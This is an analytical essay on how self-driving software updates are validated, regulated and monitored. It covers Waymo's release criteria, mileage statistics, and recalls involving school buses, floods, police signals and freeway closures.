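Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for approving a version. Some concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs, and others concern how the new version will probably drive.

One of these compares the new version with a model of a human driver in scenarios where somebody else creates the danger. One such model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict. Waymo divides the scenarios into groups and sets a minimum score for each group, based on whether the car does better or worse than the model. Because the score is an average, a group can score well even if the new version does worse than the old one in some of its scenarios.

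Other criteria could reveal that a new version is more dangerous. Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with those of earlier releases and with a human benchmark. It also separately examines encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. Another criterion covers improper stops, because a car that stops abruptly near fast traffic can cause a crash without hitting anyone.

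The specialist responsible for each method reports on the new version, a committee of senior managers recommends whether to approve it, and a safety board decides. Waymo sets the targets before the evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a version that misses one. No single criterion has priority, but Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

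Favarò and colleagues leave the numerical targets out of their paper, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. The safety board consists of Waymo executives, although an independent team within the company writes the safety case and challenges the methods. Waymo (2025) acknowledged in a post about the criteria that the industry has no consensus on how to demonstrate readiness.

The standard Waymo applies, "absence of unreasonable risk", comes from car engineering. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle safety, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the circumstances. Carmakers usually apply this definition to one hazard at a time, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks together. A car with 200 unrelated hazards, each seriously injuring someone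 once in a billion miles, would seriously injure someone every 5 million miles on average. Waymo's estimate of the overall collision rate partly addresses this problem.

### How many miles a check needs

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove themselves on the road alone. The reasoning is the same as for the 3,000 clean simulated runs. If R is the probability of a mile without a failure, confidence C requires n failure-free miles, where

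n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The death rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the American road-safety regulator, gives an early estimate of 1.10 for 2025. The calculation becomes

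ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 272 million miles

Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a more recent rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the rate tends to be lower early in the year, so the full-year figure is the fairer benchmark. In 2014, for example, the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

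These totals assume no deaths. With one death, the requirement at the 2025 rate rises from 272 million to 431 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution in such estimates, because it is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is right in principle, since after a single mile without a death the Gaussian formula gives a death rate of zero, with no uncertainty. But the criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with a formula that works for zero failures. It also matters little for RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement, because a fleet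 that much safer would still have about 44 deaths over that distance. It matters far more for Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion miles to show a 99.9 per cent improvement, because a fleet that safe would be expected to have only about 0.3 deaths over that distance.

Testing for less severe events takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give rates for human drivers of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The same formula requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. Even a version that injured people half as often as human drivers would probably fail the injury test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing the 3.9 million miles without an injury.

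Engineers releasing an update usually need to notice quickly if the new version is worse than the old one. If an event happens once per million miles with the old version and twice with the new one, engineers would expect five events over 5 million miles at the old rate and ten at the new rate. But the actual count varies by chance, so a count of seven, for example, could easily come from either rate.

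| Miles with the new version | Alarm at | False alarms if nothing changed | Doubled rates caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 10 events | 3% | 54% |
| 5 million | 8 events | 13% | 78% |
| 10 million | 17 events | 3% | 78% |
| 20 million | 30 events | 2% | 96% |

If the alarm is set at ten events, engineers would miss almost half of such regressions after 5 million miles. Lowering the limit to eight would catch more, but about one in eight harmless updates would also set off the alarm. The test becomes reliable after 20 million miles, but by then a bad update would have caused about 20 extra events. A company might accept that many scraped bumpers, but it should investigate the first broken leg without waiting for the statistics.

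The chances in the table depend on the number of events rather than the number of miles. For something that happens 100 times per million miles, such as very hard braking, 50,000 miles give the same chances as 5 million miles for the rarer event. Early stages can therefore catch regressions in common events quickly, but they have almost no power to detect a change in deaths. The calculation assumes that engineers know the old rate exactly and that weather and traffic stay the same.

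### Whether the old version's miles count

A company that updates its software every few weeks will never drive 272 million miles with one version. A fleet that covered 2 million miles a week would need more than two and a half years to drive that far. The company can therefore use such totals only if some of the miles driven by earlier versions count as evidence for the current one.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, has argued that after a software change, a developer may have to start counting miles from zero again unless it shows that the old evidence still applies. With conventional software, a developer can sometimes show this, because a change to the code for the windscreen wipers need not affect the code for the brakes. But training usually adjusts all the weights of a neural network at once, so engineers can't identify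 a part of the driving that the update didn't affect.

Waymo does use some old evidence. Favarò and colleagues combine tests of the new version with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant", for instance to follow trends and find regressions. How much Waymo relies on the older data depends on how much the system has changed, and the choice affects its confidence in the result. This is sensible, but Waymo decides which of its own miles are relevant, and a company under pressure to release may count too many.

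Hawke and colleagues at Wayve expected safety arguments for learned driving systems to draw on a large and changing body of evidence, and pointed to medicine as a precedent. They hoped similar methods would let a company revalidate an updated system quickly, but called this "an open question".

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for system-safety researchers, takes a position between counting every old mile and counting none. It objects that Kalra and Paddock reason as if nothing were known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to trust it, so the useful calculation is how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence. The author still considers the simple calculation a useful check, because if a claim fails even on the assumption that nothing has changed and all the miles count, it is certainly too optimistic.

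For example, an update may have either left the rate of an event at one per million miles or doubled it. Engineers with no other evidence might give the doubling a probability of 50 per cent. After a million miles without an event, that probability falls to 27 per cent. But if only 3 of the company's last 60 updates had made such an event noticeably more common, 5 per cent would be a more reasonable starting point, and the same million miles would reduce it to 1.9 per cent. Miles driven by earlier versions help engineers estimate how often updates go wrong, but they do not count as miles driven by the new version.

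This works only if the new update resembles the earlier ones. A company that replaces its whole network after 60 minor adjustments can't rely on the record of those adjustments. Averages also can't reveal a particular regression. The new version may fail to stop for school buses even if the old one stopped for 10,000 of them. It would need to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day could reach that number in three days, but 5 per cent of that fleet would take two months.

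For this reason, Koopman's rule is the better default for severe failures in specific situations. For overall crash rates, counting miles from earlier versions at a reduced weight seems justified, provided the company sets the weight before it sees how the new version performs.

### What manufacturers must show before an update

Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, regulators mainly assess the manufacturer's process and don't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving before each update. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. Before sending an update, it has to determine whether the change affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, obtain a new or extended approval. It also has to show that a car can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if the installation fails. These rules protect drivers more directly from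 a failed installation than from an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

An update to an automated lane-keeping system must also meet the driving requirements in UN Regulation 157. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that this regulation and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the European regulation ties that baseline to the system's own operating domain. This can make a large difference because a system that drives only on motorways could have fewer crashes per mile than people have on all roads, but more than people have on motorways.

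The UN regulation of June 2026 for fully driverless systems requires a safety case, so an update must not undermine the argument that the approval is based on. UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, also relies on a safety case and lets the developer choose the engineering methods. After an update, the developer has to work out which claims in the safety case depended on tests of the old version. If the update includes a newly trained network, these could include almost every claim about how the car drives.

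California, which revised its rules in April 2026, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. These resemble the stages of a release, but a permit covers a company's operation rather than a single version of its model. As long as the cars operate within the conditions the permit allows, the company generally decides whether an ordinary update is ready.

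China gives its government a more direct role. Since 2021, manufacturers have needed approval before they add or change automated-driving functions by remote update. Rules from 2025 also forbid them to use remote updates to conceal defects. Requiring approval for each change lets someone outside the company stop a bad update before it reaches cars on the road, but it can also delay an urgent correction.

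### Accepting risk now for safer cars later

Delaying a release leaves people at greater risk if the new software is safer than what they use in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared two policies. One allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Webb and colleagues cite the report in arguing for rapid deployment.

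The result depends heavily on how much the cars learn from use. About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If self-driving cars that were 10 per cent safer had covered a tenth of the miles, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. If an early start also made the cars 50 per cent safer two years sooner than otherwise, it would save roughly another 1,500 lives in each of those two years. In this example, most of the benefit comes from faster improvement. If the company could learn as much from safety drivers, shadow mode and simulation, most of the case for an early start would disappear.

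By the same arithmetic, releasing cars that are at first more dangerous than human drivers can reduce total deaths. If the cars were 10 per cent more dangerous for two years, they would cause about 730 extra deaths, but two years of being 50 per cent safer would prevent about 3,700. Kalra and Groves did not propose this, since their early policy required the cars to be safer from the start. But anyone who counts only total deaths has to accept such a release if the forecast is reliable.

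In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier describes a recent version of the dispute. A neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone. By contrast, someone who wrote a book on driverless cars finds it odd that road tests continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. Readers of Schneier's blog replied that deaths alone do not halt a drug trial. Its supervisors compare the patients who take the drug with those who don't.

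That reply addresses deaths but not consent. Volunteers in a drug trial know about the risk, agree to take it and can withdraw. None of this is true of a cyclist next to a car with new software, who probably can't tell which version is driving. She may not share the benefit either. Human driving in the United States causes about 11 deaths per billion miles. Suppose 8 of these are people in vehicles and 3 are pedestrians or cyclists. A new system that killed 4 people in vehicles and 5 pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance would reduce the total to 9 but make the road more dangerous for people outside vehicles.

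Defenders of early deployment can answer that nobody consents individually to learner drivers either. Society accepts the risk they bring through laws and driving tests. This is a fair reply, but it supports public rules for new software rather than leaving the decision to the company. A bad update can also endanger many more people than a learner driver can, because it can reach thousands of cars overnight.

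The objection justifies requiring more than a lower total number of deaths, but it does not justify a ban on road testing, because the human driving that would continue under a ban also kills people who never agreed to the risk. A company could publish the limits at which it will stop a release, show that no group of road users faces a higher risk, and let an outside body see the results. ISO 26262 allows such conditions, since under it the acceptability of a risk depends on society's moral concepts as well as the size of the risk.

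The case for releasing quickly is weaker for an update than for the first self-driving cars, because passengers already have the old version. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and has one serious crash per million miles. An update that made crashes 10 per cent rarer would prevent one crash a month, while one that doubled the rate would cause ten more. If those are the only two possible outcomes, sending the update to every car at once lowers the expected number of crashes only if the chance of a doubling is below about 9 per cent.

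If a new version doubles the crash rate, releasing it to 5 per cent of the fleet first limits the expected harm to half an extra crash in the first month. But the other cars go a month without the possible improvement, which would have prevented about one crash. The updated cars would drive only 500,000 miles in that month, too few to detect a change in serious crashes. But if near misses were 100 times as common as crashes and also doubled, engineers would see about 100 instead of 50, and could stop the release before it reached the rest of the fleet.

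## When an update makes cars worse on public roads

In the autumn of 2025, a software release made Waymo's driverless cars worse at waiting for school buses, and the company's records show which release it was. Most other failures on public roads are harder to attribute to an update, because the car may never have handled the situation properly, or engineers may have tried and failed to fix a known fault. The difference matters because going back to the previous version helps only if that version was better.

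Much of the evidence comes from recalls. A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles on American roads has to report it to NHTSA and correct it. This legally counts as a recall even if the correction is a software download.

### The school-bus release of August 2025

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until it finishes loading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, contains Waymo's account of how its cars came to break this rule.

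The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus was still loading. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

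The fault therefore came from combining the new predictions with the older feature for priority vehicles, which had caused no such trouble with the old predictions. Engineers who tested the new predictions alone might have found them more accurate on average than before. To find the fault in simulation, they would have needed a closed-loop scenario in which the car waited for a loading bus and could move off too early.

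| Date | What happened | Days since the first known event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release | |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it widely | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
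| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |

Waymo found the 22 September event through its field monitoring, but only later recognised it as the first of its kind. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often and traced the increase to the new predictions. By then an Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a bus, and NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report.

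Waymo links the fault to 12 police citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, but to no collisions. The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, described a Waymo passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

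The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or some 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, which works out to one citation per 1.5 million miles. If an early stage of the release had covered 2 million miles at that rate, Waymo would have expected 1.3 citations, with about a one-in-four chance of none. Police don't see every offence, so the cars must have passed buses illegally more often than they were cited, but Waymo could count the other cases only by searching its own logs.

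The report's field for the cause is blank, so it is unclear whether gradient training caused the change. The "method" that Waymo changed could have been a newly trained network, a different network design or ordinary code, and nothing in the report shows that conflicting gradients were involved. The case is strong evidence that an update can cause a regression across a fleet, but it doesn't show what happens between one training step and the next.

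The release may not explain every stopped school bus that a Waymo passed that year. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city since May, counting from three months before the release. Waymo's engineers were also investigating an increase in such events, which suggests that some had happened before the increase.

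### Buses passed after the correction

In December 2025, Waymo said that updates it finished installing on 17 November had raised its cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. On 1 December, after Waymo's 20th citation of the school year, the Austin school district published videos of Waymo cars passing its buses.

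On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

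This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car stopped and raised the right question, but a person answered it incorrectly, so correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented the failure. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so a company that claims to do better than human drivers in this situation may be promising very little.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

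The cars may have improved after the correction even though most of the incidents came later. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the correction and the inquiry. Even if the weekly rate of incidents had fallen to a quarter of what it was, about as many would have occurred after the correction as during those nine weeks. The fleet also grew, which would tend to increase the number of incidents. But the correction did not end the behaviour, and if citations did stop in March, a later change to the software or to remote assistance may be the reason.

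### Floods and police signals

Waymo's next recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars whose software might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

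Waymo does not link this weakness to any release. The recall covers software used in cars since March 2022, so the cars had probably never handled the situation reliably. Another empty Waymo had already had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

On the day of the second event, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps while engineers worked on a lasting fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets despite these limits.

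Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 concerning police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' summary of the filing, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped at an intersection on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision. It gives the speed as 8 miles an hour and records damage but no injuries.

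A driver has to remember an officer's signal after losing sight of the officer. A network that recognises hand signals perfectly in single images could still fail to do this, and a test that scores one image at a time could miss the failure. There is no evidence in the published accounts that an earlier version did better. Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

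### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its cars soon had trouble with roadworks, and the company tried several remedies over the following year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first failures, in which one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures.

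On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The cars had entered the roadworks from the next lane rather than by passing a ramp sign, so measures designed around the Phoenix events might not have stopped them. A passenger told CBS News that during one incident in May, his car sped up among construction signs and lights while police followed.

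Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It then installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, before the last of the 3,871 affected vehicles received the update on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

The incidents in the next recall began on 1 October, 98 days after the return. Waymo counted eight incidents by 6 November, when it changed the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. AutoSpies reports three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that those cars had entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

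California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic.

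*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the ban was made through a change to Waymo's permit. Before its cars can return, the company has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The permit change does not identify a bad software version that Waymo could replace. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and kept testing there with people at the wheel.

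On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for the closed freeway lanes and one for the police signals. Both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had no remedy yet for the closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

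The freeway failures look like a situation the cars never learned to handle reliably, followed by fixes that did not last. Waymo does not identify any release that made the failures worse. It could argue that the June software lowered the rate of such incidents even as the cars drove more, since it expanded its service in August and began freeway rides in Austin in September. Outsiders can't test that argument without knowing how many closures the cars encountered. But the June update was supposed to keep cars out of lanes under construction, and three cars entered the same closure on one day in November.

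### Two Tesla releases

Tesla withdrew a release much faster in October 2021. Version 10.3 of its FSD Beta software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking, and the company returned cars to version 10.2 within about a day. Its recall covered 11,704 vehicles. Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which made the software misjudge other vehicles' speed.

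This was a clear regression, but it came from how the software ran on the car rather than from training, so testing the network in a data centre could have missed it. Drivers noticed the false warnings at once and reported them. When a Waymo drove past a school bus, the car gave no such sign of a problem, and often nobody was inside to report it.

When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained problems with version 12.4 in 2024, he said the training had put too much weight on interventions, moments when a driver takes over, and too little on ordinary driving. His explanation fits the two-weight example, where a larger share of rare clips slowed progress on the common case, but it was brief and included no measurements that others could check.

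| Case | Best description | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Regression | Waymo links the behaviour to one release |
| Waymo and school buses, after November 2025 | Incomplete fix | Cars kept passing buses, at least once for a different reason |
| Waymo and flooded roads | Never mastered | No release named, and software since 2022 affected |
| Waymo and construction zones, spring 2026 | Never mastered | Failures within months of the first freeway rides, and no release named |
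| Waymo and closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Failed fix | Similar incidents after the June update |
| Waymo and police signals | Never mastered | No sign that an earlier version remembered the signal |
| Tesla FSD Beta 10.3 | Regression | The fault arrived with the release, through a communication failure |
| Tesla FSD 12.4 | Probable regression | Musk's account of the training data |

The labels for situations the software never mastered are the least certain. A company may not name a release that introduced a fault, either because the fault was always there or because nobody checked how older versions behaved. Engineers could find out which by running the older versions in simulations of the same incidents.

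### From the first report to a lasting correction

Field monitoring works best when engineers count a specific error and divide by the number of chances the cars had to make it. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 loading school buses a day. The old version wrongly passes one in 5,000, and the new version one in 1,000. Over ten school days, engineers would expect two passings with the old version and ten with the new one, but they might see no collisions with either. An alarm set to go off at six passings would catch the new version 93 per cent of the time and would go off for the old version less than 2 per cent of the time.

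Engineers can't rely on the software that made the error to count such errors, because if it wrongly classifies a move as allowed, it won't log the move as a mistake. They need a separate program that searches the logs for moments when a bus was stopped and the car was moving, and they need evidence from outside the company. The bus in the NTSB's account carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so school districts could identify offending cars without Waymo's data.

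Narrowing the operating domain is usually the fastest way to protect people from a known danger. Waymo did this on the day of the April flood. The school-bus report mentions no similar restriction during the 38 days before the company decided on a correction, or during the 18 days the correction then took to reach every car. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had solved the problem. That would have reduced service by just over eight hours a day. Avoiding only streets with active bus stops would have reduced it less, if the company had reliable bus timetables.

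A restriction protects people only if it covers the conditions in which the cars fail. Waymo's April limits applied to faster roads with a high risk of flooding, and by May it had to pause service in two states. Engineers who don't yet understand a failure should therefore start with a broader restriction than they may need and relax it as they learn more. This is expensive for the company and inconvenient for passengers, but the company can lift a restriction in a day if it proves unnecessary.

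After that, engineers can restore the old version or write a hotfix, a small correction sent out between normal releases. Restoring the old version is attractive after a regression because engineers already know how it drives. Tesla did this in 2021, but Waymo chose a hotfix for the school buses and doesn't explain why in its report. One good reason would be that the August release had made the cars safer in other situations, and going back would have undone those improvements. Restoring an old version wouldn't have helped with floods and closed lanes, because no earlier version handled them better.

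A hotfix is also an update, so it can cause a regression. Waymo validated the school-bus correction and then installed it gradually over 12 days. This limited the harm that a bad correction could do, but left some cars with the known fault for longer. The last citation came on 14 November, three days before the installation ended. A company could avoid much of this trade-off by keeping cars away from school buses until they receive the correction.

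A recall often comes after the cars have been corrected. Waymo filed the school-bus report 23 days after the last car had received the correction, and the police-signal report 13 days after. But it filed the November report on closed lanes with no correction ready. The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to when people were in danger. Recalls are useful because the company has to publish dates, numbers and an explanation, which others can compare with what happens next.

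Checking that a fix works takes longer than installing it. Waymo's 13 construction-zone events in the spring occurred on only three dates, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so engineers testing a fix should count closures rather than cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 different closures without a failure. At 20 new closures a night, that would take 150 nights, longer than the 98 days between Waymo's return to the freeways and the first incident in the November recall.

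Safety drivers could do some of this checking before passengers return, and engineers could simulate variations of each closure. The engineers should also test similar situations that the correction was not written for. After Phoenix, for example, they might have asked how else a car could get into a closed lane, and tested gaps between cones.

### Fewer crashes in the same year

While Waymo was recalling its software, its published safety record improved. In December 2025, it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, according to NPR. By November 2026, according to Potter, it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. If the two figures for serious crashes used the same comparison, Waymo's rate fell from 9 to 5 per cent of the human rate, a drop of more than 40 per cent.

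These are the company's own claims, but they have some support. In a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found the cars safer than human drivers, according to NPR. The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, cited in its article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars. If miles quadrupled while crashes tripled, for instance, the rate would fall by a quarter.

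Both records can be accurate. The simplest reason is that a crash rate counts only crashes. The cars that passed school buses in 2025 hit nobody, so the regression did not raise the rate, however often cars passed buses. Driving in closed freeway lanes did not raise it either, since Waymo reported no collisions there.

A dangerous behaviour that does cause crashes can still disappear into the total. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and 1 per cent of these crashes involve school buses. A new version makes school-bus crashes ten times as common and all others 10 per cent rarer. The rate becomes

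0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.991

and the fleet is slightly safer overall, although children at bus stops face ten times the danger. This is the same effect as the average loss that falls while a rare clip gets worse, but here people are exposed to it.

A bad release is even harder to spot in cumulative figures. By mid-November 2025, Waymo's cars had driven roughly 130 million miles, about 18 million of them while the faulty release was in wide use. If that release had doubled the rate of serious crashes, the rate over all 130 million miles would have risen by only about 14 per cent, and a claimed reduction of 91 per cent would have fallen to about 90 per cent.

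The average can also fall because the cars drive on different roads. Imagine a fleet that has 2 crashes per million miles on city streets and would have 0.5 on freeways. In the first year it drives only in cities. In the second, 30 per cent of its miles are on freeways, and an update has made it worse on both kinds of road, with rates of 2.1 and 0.6. Its overall rate is now

0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.65

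which is 17.5 per cent lower than before. Waymo added freeways in the period when its figures improved, so the human benchmark has to reflect the same mix of roads. To find out whether a particular update made the cars worse, outsiders would need crashes, traffic violations and miles for each release, separated by type of road.
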